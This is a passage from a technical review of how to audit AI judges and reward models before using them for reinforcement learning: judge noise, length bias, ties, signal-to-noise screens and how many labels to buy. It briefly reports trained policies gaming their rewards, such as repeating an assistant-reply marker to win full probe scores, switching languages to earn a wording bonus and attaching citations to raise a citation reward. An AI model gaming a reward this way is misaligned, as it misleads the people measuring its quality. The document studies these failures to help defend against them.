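| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

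With the original reward model, Qwen's answers became 21% longer while their quality hardly improved. The edited reward model improved quality more, with only 4% more words. The selection formulas predict this pattern when a bias accounts for much of the within-prompt variance. If Claude Sonnet 5 favours long answers, the true difference in quality would be larger than the table shows.

Llama improved by the same amount with either version of the reward model, so the edit made its answers shorter and less flattering but no better. This is possibly because length and quality were more closely linked among Llama's samples, which would make the bias less harmful to the ranking, but the published results don't include a test of this. The results show that reducing a bias can change what a policy learns, but with only two policies and one reward model, they are weak evidence of how often it raises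 quality.

### An accurate judge with almost constant scores

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to confirm that a judge needs variance. It compares three ways of using a language model to check answers against a rubric. The first, a generative judge, writes a verdict for each criterion. The second compares the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No", but Xie and colleagues did not train policies with it. The third, a probe, is a small classifier that uses the language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. They trained their probes on verdicts from GPT-4o.

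Xie and colleagues first tested the judges on a fixed bank of science answers. They then used each of the five judges in the table below to train Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 prompts, with four samples per prompt. GPT-4o graded each trained policy's answers to 100 other questions. Test-bank accuracy is macro-F1, which averages performance on met and unmet criteria and equals 1 for a perfect judge. The next two columns describe the judge's scores for the policy's samples at the end of training, where they report them.

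| Judge | Test-bank accuracy | Mean reward | SD within a group | Trained policy's score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | – | – | 0.562 (0.490 to 0.631) |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.643 (0.573 to 0.708) |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | – | – | 0.588 (0.514 to 0.659) |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 (0.432 to 0.575) |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 (0.523 to 0.662) |

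The 8B probe was the most accurate judge on the test bank but trained the worst policy. Its rewards were almost constant within each group, which Xie and colleagues suggest gave GRPO too little variation to learn from. This matches Razin and colleagues' warning that an accurate reward model can still train a policy poorly.

However, the evidence for this explanation is thin. Xie and colleagues examined only eight groups (32 answers) per judge, all from the end of training. The rewards may have varied more at the start and become constant because the policy had learned to satisfy the probe. In that case, the lack of variance would be a result of training and could not explain early progress. Xie and colleagues also trained only one policy per judge, and the policies' intervals mostly overlap.

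GRPO's division by the standard deviation (SD) further complicates the explanation. If the run used the standard formula, the division would have scaled up score differences even when the SD was 0.0005, so the updates would not have been small. They would have depended on tiny differences near the top of the scale, which may have had little to do with quality.

A separate problem is that the 8B probe seems to have accepted answers that GPT-4o would reject. The probe gave its policy's answers an average reward of 1.000, but GPT-4o gave that policy only 0.506 on the final test. The generative judge gave its policy an average of 0.706, and GPT-4o gave that policy 0.594. These comparisons are rough because the questions differ. In one example, the probe's policy had repeated the marker that introduces an assistant's reply, and GPT-4o scored the answer at zero. The test bank contained ordinary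 answers, so it could not show how the probe would treat the answers that training produced.

Between the other two judges with reported SDs, greater variance brought no visible advantage. The generative judge's scores varied about three times as much within a group as the 1.7B probe's, but the policy trained with it scored lower (0.594 against 0.643), though that difference could be due to chance. The generative judge also needed 10.7 times as much computing time for judging.

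### Fewer ties do not always train a better policy

Ties offer another test of whether more variation helps, since a group of responses that all tie has no effect on training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed how judges reported their verdicts and measured ties, verdict accuracy and the quality of the trained policies.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on medical and science questions, with eight samples per question. The training judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B graded the final policies on two tests in each subject, giving 16 comparisons for each change in the method.

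Replacing true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. The ratings produced a better policy in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of eight with the smaller judge. Finer scores seem to help when the judge can use them well, but a weak judge may break ties almost at random.

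When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was the judge, asking for its verdict before its written critique instead of after it made ties more common in every case, but all the trained policies scored higher.

| Policy and subject | Tied pairs, critique first | Tied pairs, verdict first | Policy's two test scores, critique first | Policy's two test scores, verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 36.3% | 43.7% | 0.140 and 0.266 | 0.153 and 0.275 |
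| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 32.5% | 33.9% | 0.371 and 0.302 | 0.414 and 0.346 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 38.0% | 45.5% | 0.260 and 0.313 | 0.261 and 0.324 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 26.3% | 33.6% | 0.558 and 0.516 | 0.572 and 0.528 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it in its verdict. If so, some of the differences the judge found between answers when it wrote the critique first were errors, and losing them would do no harm. Several of the eight score gains are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, but none supports the idea that fewer ties lead to a better policy.

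An even larger change in ties had no visible effect on the trained policies' scores. With GPT-OSS-20B judging Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers, leaving out the critique raised the share of tied pairs from 34.8% to 69.4%, and the share of groups in which all eight scores were equal from 6.2% to 38.8%. The trained policies scored almost the same, with 0.262 against 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 against 0.321 on the other medical test. The tie rates cover only the first 80 training steps of one run, so this result doesn't establish a general rule.

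More ties can still accompany worse results. When the small judge checked all the criteria in one request instead of one at a time, the share of tied pairs on science questions rose from 32.5% to 57.0% for one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other. Three of the four test scores fell, but the judge also became more lenient and, in most cases, less accurate, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the ties.

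More accurate scores did not always train better policies either. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts for both policies in both subjects, but training on the ratings usually produced better policies. The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because a rating that misses by one point earns 90% credit while a wrong true-or-false verdict earns none. Both figures also depend on labels from three stronger AI models, including GPT-OSS-120B, the final examiner.

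Li and colleagues tested two ways of deliberately adding reward variance in maths training. An exact checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so correct answers are tied. DARLING breaks those ties by giving more reward to correct answers that differ in meaning. The other method, a wording bonus, gives more reward to correct answers that use unusual phrases. Wrong answers still get zero under both methods. Across four competition benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 23.4% of problems on a single attempt after ordinary GRPO, 26.9% after DARLING and 22.5% with the wording bonus. The model often earned the wording bonus by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

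## How to audit a judge before training on its rankings

Thomson Reuters has published the method it used to screen AI judges before training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company retrained open-weight models for legal, tax and journalistic work. AI judges supplied the rewards for tasks such as drafting a document, where no program can fully check the result.

Chen and colleagues distinguish a judge's reliability from its calibration, which is how closely differences in its scores match the differences in quality that experts see. Experts could not review the results after every change to a judge's instructions or settings, so the team used reliability as an inexpensive first screen. Judges that passed still needed expert review and trial training runs.

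### Thomson's noise screen

The screen uses P prompts, N samples for each prompt and J scores for each sample. Every score comes from a separate call to the same judge with the same settings. The team then calculates:

- Judge noise variance = average variance of the J scores for one sample
- Single-call variance = average variance among a prompt's samples when each sample keeps one of its J scores, drawn at random
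- SNR = √(single-call variance ÷ judge noise variance − 1)

Single-call variance matches training, where the judge scores each sample once. Averaging the J scores first would hide much of the noise present in training.

The random draw doesn't need to be simulated, because its expected result is the variance of the sample means plus the noise variance × (J − 1) ÷ J. For the four samples with two scores each in the earlier table, this gives 0.333 + 0.50 × ½ = 0.583. The SNR is then √(0.583 ÷ 0.50 − 1), or about 0.41.

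The square of this SNR is the stable sample variance divided by the judge noise variance, so it contains the same information as reliability. An SNR of 1 means a reliability of 0.5, and an SNR of 2 means 0.8. For a judge that scores at random, the expected squared SNR is zero, however many samples and scores the team collects. But the "signal" here includes feature bias, whereas the sign formula from Zheng and colleagues compares true quality with all the judge's errors.

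Chen and colleagues used the screen to choose the judge model, its instructions, how long it reasoned and how many criteria it assessed in one call. They rejected configurations in which noise dominated, but did not try to maximise the SNR. Based on these tests and expert calibration, they used small judges for simple tasks and reserved full reasoning for the hardest judgements. They also grouped related checks into one call, keeping batches small enough that grading did not become too ambiguous. Their description of the screen gives no cut-off or measured SNRs.

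They report that the SNR helped to predict whether a reward would rise during training. That is weak evidence that a judge is good, because a policy can also raise its reward by exploiting a bias in the judge. Some of the gains in their own citation reward came from the policy learning to attach citations, which is an easy change. While training the smaller model, the share of claims without a citation fell from about 13% to 1%, but the share with an irrelevant citation fell only from 19% to 14%. The share of claims that the judge found to be supported by the cited source rose from 47% to 65%, so the policy did more than add citations.

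### A full audit

A noise screen is the first half of an audit. The second half needs reference labels.

1. Draw new samples from the current policy on a random selection of training prompts. Use the same group size and temperature as in training.
2. Score each sample several times with the exact judge setup that training will use, including the model version, instructions, temperature and number of criteria per call. Check that every score comes from a new reply.
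3. Estimate the judge noise and stable sample variance with the formulas given earlier. Count the tied pairs, and the groups in which all the scores are equal, in a single round of scoring.
4. Get reference labels for every sample on a random subset of the prompts. Hide the judge's scores from the raters, and have a second rater label some of the samples independently to measure label error.
5. Calculate the within-prompt correlation and recovery for each round of scores separately, then average the results. Averaging the scores first would make a judge that scores only once in training look better than it is.
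6. Measure each known bias, using the labels or controlled rewrites, and divide its effect by the within-prompt quality spread.
7. Compare the features of the samples the judge chooses with those of the samples it rejects. Repeat the comparison using the labels to choose.

The two tie counts in step 3 can differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of eight samples, of which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs tie, but the group still affects training because its scores are not all equal.

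The comparison in step 7 shows which features training on the judge's choices would make more common. It needs the labels as a baseline because the best samples may be longer. Reading some of the chosen and rejected samples side by side can also reveal features nobody thought to measure.

### The worked example

Suppose a team audits the judge from the earlier selection example, which has a quality variance of 0.04, a length bias variance of 0.09 and a noise variance of 0.03. The team doesn't know these numbers in advance. It draws four samples for each of 200 prompts, scores every sample four times and obtains labels for 100 of the prompts. For simplicity, the labels have no error and length is unrelated to quality. The table shows the expected results.

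| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge noise variance | 0.03 |
| Stable sample variance | 0.13 |
| SNR | 2.08 |
| Reliability | 0.81 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.50 |
| Recovery with best-of-four | 50% |
| Bias-to-spread ratio for length | 1.5 |
| Extra length of chosen samples over rejected ones | 154 words |
| The same comparison when the labels choose | 0 words |

The judge easily passes the noise screen. With 3,200 scores, the 95% interval for reliability is about 0.79 to 0.83, so collecting more scores would not change the result.

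The team should not train with this judge yet, because quality makes up only 31% of the stable variance in its scores. The labels have a within-prompt variance of 0.04, and the stable variance is 0.13. The measured length bias of 0.30 points per standard deviation of length adds a variance of 0.09 (0.30²), which accounts for the rest. If the measured biases had explained less than 0.09, some other feature of the answers would also have been affecting the scores.

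This judge produces no ties because its scores are fractional. If it scored only in whole points, about 57% of pairs would tie, assuming the prompts' average scores are spread evenly between whole numbers.

Checking that a judge's scores are close to human labels doesn't show whether it can rank samples. In *Loupe* (2026), a study of agents that make videos, a judge gives credit to each step of an agent's work. Three repeat scores differed by no more than 0.1 on 93.6% of steps, and the judge was within 0.1 of human annotators in 91.8% of 500 comparisons. These results show that the judge is stable and close to human ratings, but a judge that gives every step the same credit could do equally well if most good and bad steps deserve credits within 0.1 of each other.

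*CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to generate pages for learning environments, chose between judge instructions by how well the resulting rankings matched human ratings of 128 pages. A small model and a large model each generated eight pages for each of eight prompts. A judge could therefore score well by recognising the stronger model's pages. Calculating the agreement separately for each model's pages on each prompt would remove this advantage.

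### How many labels to buy

The next table gives approximate 95% margins for the example judge. It assumes normally distributed scores and four labelled samples per prompt.

| Labelled prompts | Labels | Margin for within-prompt correlation | Margin for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | ±0.17 | ±30 points |
| 100 | 400 | ±0.08 | ±15 points |
| 400 | 1,600 | ±0.04 | ±8 points |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | ±0.03 | ±5 points |

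Recovery needs more labels because it depends on only one chosen sample per prompt, while the correlation uses all four. The bias is easier to measure: with 100 labelled prompts, a bias-to-spread ratio of 1.5 would have an interval of about 1.3 to 1.7, which is enough to show that the bias exceeds the quality spread. A team with a small budget can therefore identify a severe known bias before it can estimate recovery precisely.

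Intervals from real data can be wider than this calculation gives. Landesberg's interval for the within-prompt correlation on 5,000 prompts was about twice as wide. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts is safer than the formula, but it is still rough with only 25 prompts.

An auditor can save money by having a second AI judge provide most of the labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how much this can save when the aim is to estimate a model's average score. In their setup, a small set of answers has both true labels and a judge's labels, and a large set has only the judge's labels. An evaluator can average the judge's labels over the large set, then correct that average using the difference between the two kinds of label on the small set.

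This removes the judge's bias from the estimate, but the size of the small set still limits precision. Even with unlimited judge labels, the estimate is no more precise than one from 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times as many true labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong labels, no unbiased method can do better using only the labels and not the content of the prompts.

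If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is provably at most 0.5. Judge labels can therefore at most halve the number of true labels needed. With 500 true labels and any number of judge labels, an evaluator cannot do better than with 1,000 true labels alone.

In tests of right-or-wrong judging on two benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor exceeded two only when top models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. Larger savings are also possible when an answer is much easier to check than to produce.

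High agreement with the true labels does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the labeling needed. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge marks a random 90% of its answers correct. The judge's average is unbiased and its verdicts match the true labels 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but they are uncorrelated with those labels.

The factor-of-two limit applies to a model's average score, so it does not directly limit the savings in an audit of within-prompt ranking. But Landesberg's results suggest those savings can also be small. With a quarter of the prompts labelled, the interval for recovery was 8.1 points wide. It would have been about 8.8 points wide with the same labels and no predictions for the other prompts.

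A team choosing between judges should test them on the same labelled samples and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between them. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight judges assessed whether sources supported factual claims, and all their confidence intervals overlapped. Comparing two judges sample by sample can be more sensitive than comparing their separate intervals, because a difficult sample affects both judges.

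### Which cut-offs have evidence

An SNR of 1 means that signal and noise are equal, but it is not necessarily the right pass mark for training. Low reliability is a reason to fix a judge, but repeatability alone is not enough to choose or approve one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, asking for only a verdict, without a critique, produced the most repeatable judgements but gave the best policy in only three of 16 comparisons. Asking for a verdict followed by a critique gave the best policy in 12.

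Some evidence from best-of-four selection supports Landesberg's suggested minimum of 0.4 for the within-prompt correlation, but this threshold may not transfer to other data. In two further tests with 300 prompts each, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.63 on RewardBench2 and 0.62 on HelpSteer2, but recovery was 86.7% on RewardBench2 and 49.5% on HelpSteer2. The tests used different labels and different numbers of answers per prompt (four for RewardBench2 and two for HelpSteer2), so the correlation alone could not have predicted recovery.

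Under the formula given earlier, a bias-to-spread ratio of 0.5 means that the judge puts 85% of pairs in the right order. Whether that is acceptable is a judgement call that depends on how easily the policy can produce more of the feature. A team might accept a ratio of 0.5 for a one-off selection but require a much lower one for a long training run. Ties have no established limit either, since policies trained with more ties sometimes did better.

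A reasonable minimum is that the whole 95% interval for recovery lies above zero. Meeting it shows only that the judge is better than random selection on the current samples. The team still has to decide how much improvement would justify the cost of training. A short training run with expert ratings at the end is a more direct test than any of these cut-offs.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

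The example shows how much depends on choosing the right remedy.

| Change to the judge | Scores per sample | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average four scores | 4 | 0.54 |
| Halve the length bias | 1 | 0.66 |
| Do both | 4 | 0.76 |

Averaging repeat scores is the standard way to reduce noise, but it multiplies the compute needed for judging. During the first stage of reinforcement learning for Thomson's larger model, 32 GPUs ran the judges while 208 trained the model and generated its answers. If the judges' GPUs were already fully occupied, scoring each sample four times would have required 128 GPUs for the judges.

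Narrower questions can also reduce noise. Thomson's judge scores four to six criteria from 1 to 7 for drafting, reasoning and transactional tasks, instead of giving one overall grade. Chen and colleagues explain that an overall grade requires the judge to weigh several qualities against each other, which it may do differently each time.

How a team combines the criteria also affects the noise. Thomson uses a geometric mean so that a serious weakness pulls the whole score down. If three criteria score 7 and the fourth rises from 1 to 2, the geometric mean rises by 0.81 points, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary average. A noisy grade on a weak criterion therefore has a large effect, so the audit should measure noise in the final reward rather than in the separate grades.

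A high tie rate calls for finer scores or direct comparisons. *CogEvol* found that too many pages scored 4 or 5 out of 5, and rewrote the scoring instructions to use more of the scale. Combining the judge's score with another reward does not solve the problem. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score with a check of whether a plan led to success. If the judge gives every sample in a group the same score, the reward ranks them only by their chance of success.

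Another way to break ties is to use the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score. *TrustJudge* (2025) compares using the most probable score with using the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a judge might give one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

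These averages preserve distinctions that rounding would remove, but the distinctions may not reflect quality. Direct comparisons may also make distinctions that don't reflect quality. They recovered much more than separate scores in some of Landesberg's tests and less in others. After changing the scoring method, the team should recheck recovery as well as the number of ties.

To correct a bias, the team can subtract the measured effect, change the judge's instructions or hide the feature from the judge. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of agents that converse in real time, an AI judge had seemed to favour the new agents. When the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning, which a user would never hear, most of that advantage disappeared for six of the seven models. Hiding the reasoning works because the spoken answer stays the same, but a team cannot hide an answer's length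 without changing the answer.

In the same study, the advantage became a disadvantage for all seven models under an independent judge from a different model family. The two judges' rankings of the models correlated at only 0.07. Only labels can show which judge is right, and a replacement judge needs its own full audit.

No judge can help much on prompts where the samples are almost equally good. It is best to leave those prompts out of training or give them little weight, but the team has to identify them reliably, and the judge's own scores are a poor way to do that. In Landesberg's data, the spread of the judge's scores on a prompt correlated only weakly (0.36) with the spread of the labels.

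Labels on a single prompt give an imprecise estimate of how much quality varies. With four normally distributed samples, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of quality runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. It is safer to group similar prompts, such as short factual questions, and estimate one standard deviation for the group. If the labels vary no more than label error would explain, the team has no measurable quality differences to train on.

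### Repeating the audit as the policy changes

An audit covers one judge, one policy and one set of prompts. As the earlier examples showed, the within-prompt correlation can fall after a single round of selection, and a bias can affect the judge's rankings more when the policy starts to vary a feature that was nearly constant.

The parts of the audit that need no labels are practical to run at every saved checkpoint. The team can draw new samples for a fixed set of prompts and track the noise, the ties, and each feature's average and spread. New labels are worth buying when one of these changes substantially, which might mean average length moving by one within-prompt SD. That threshold is a judgement call. Labelling at a few planned checkpoints as well protects against changes the team did not think to track.

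Raters should also compare the new samples with the original policy's answers to the same prompts. If nearly every new answer has the same useless ending, comparing the new samples only with each other won't reveal the problem.

The judge can change too, especially if it runs on another company's servers. In Yorke's experiment, switching to a different judge moved the overall score by up to four points, compared with about one for a rerun. To detect an update, the team can keep some of the original samples and have the judge rescore them at each audit. A change in those scores beyond the usual noise must come from the judge or its settings, since the answers are the same.

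*Autorubric* (2026) shows why it helps to save the sampled answers. A policy's average score on 81 prompts rose by 0.039 after 25 training steps when scored by the judge that had supplied the training reward. When a different judge scored new answers from both versions, the gain was only 0.023. The smaller gain could have come from the new judge, the new answers or both. Scoring the same saved answers from before and after training with both judges would have separated these explanations.
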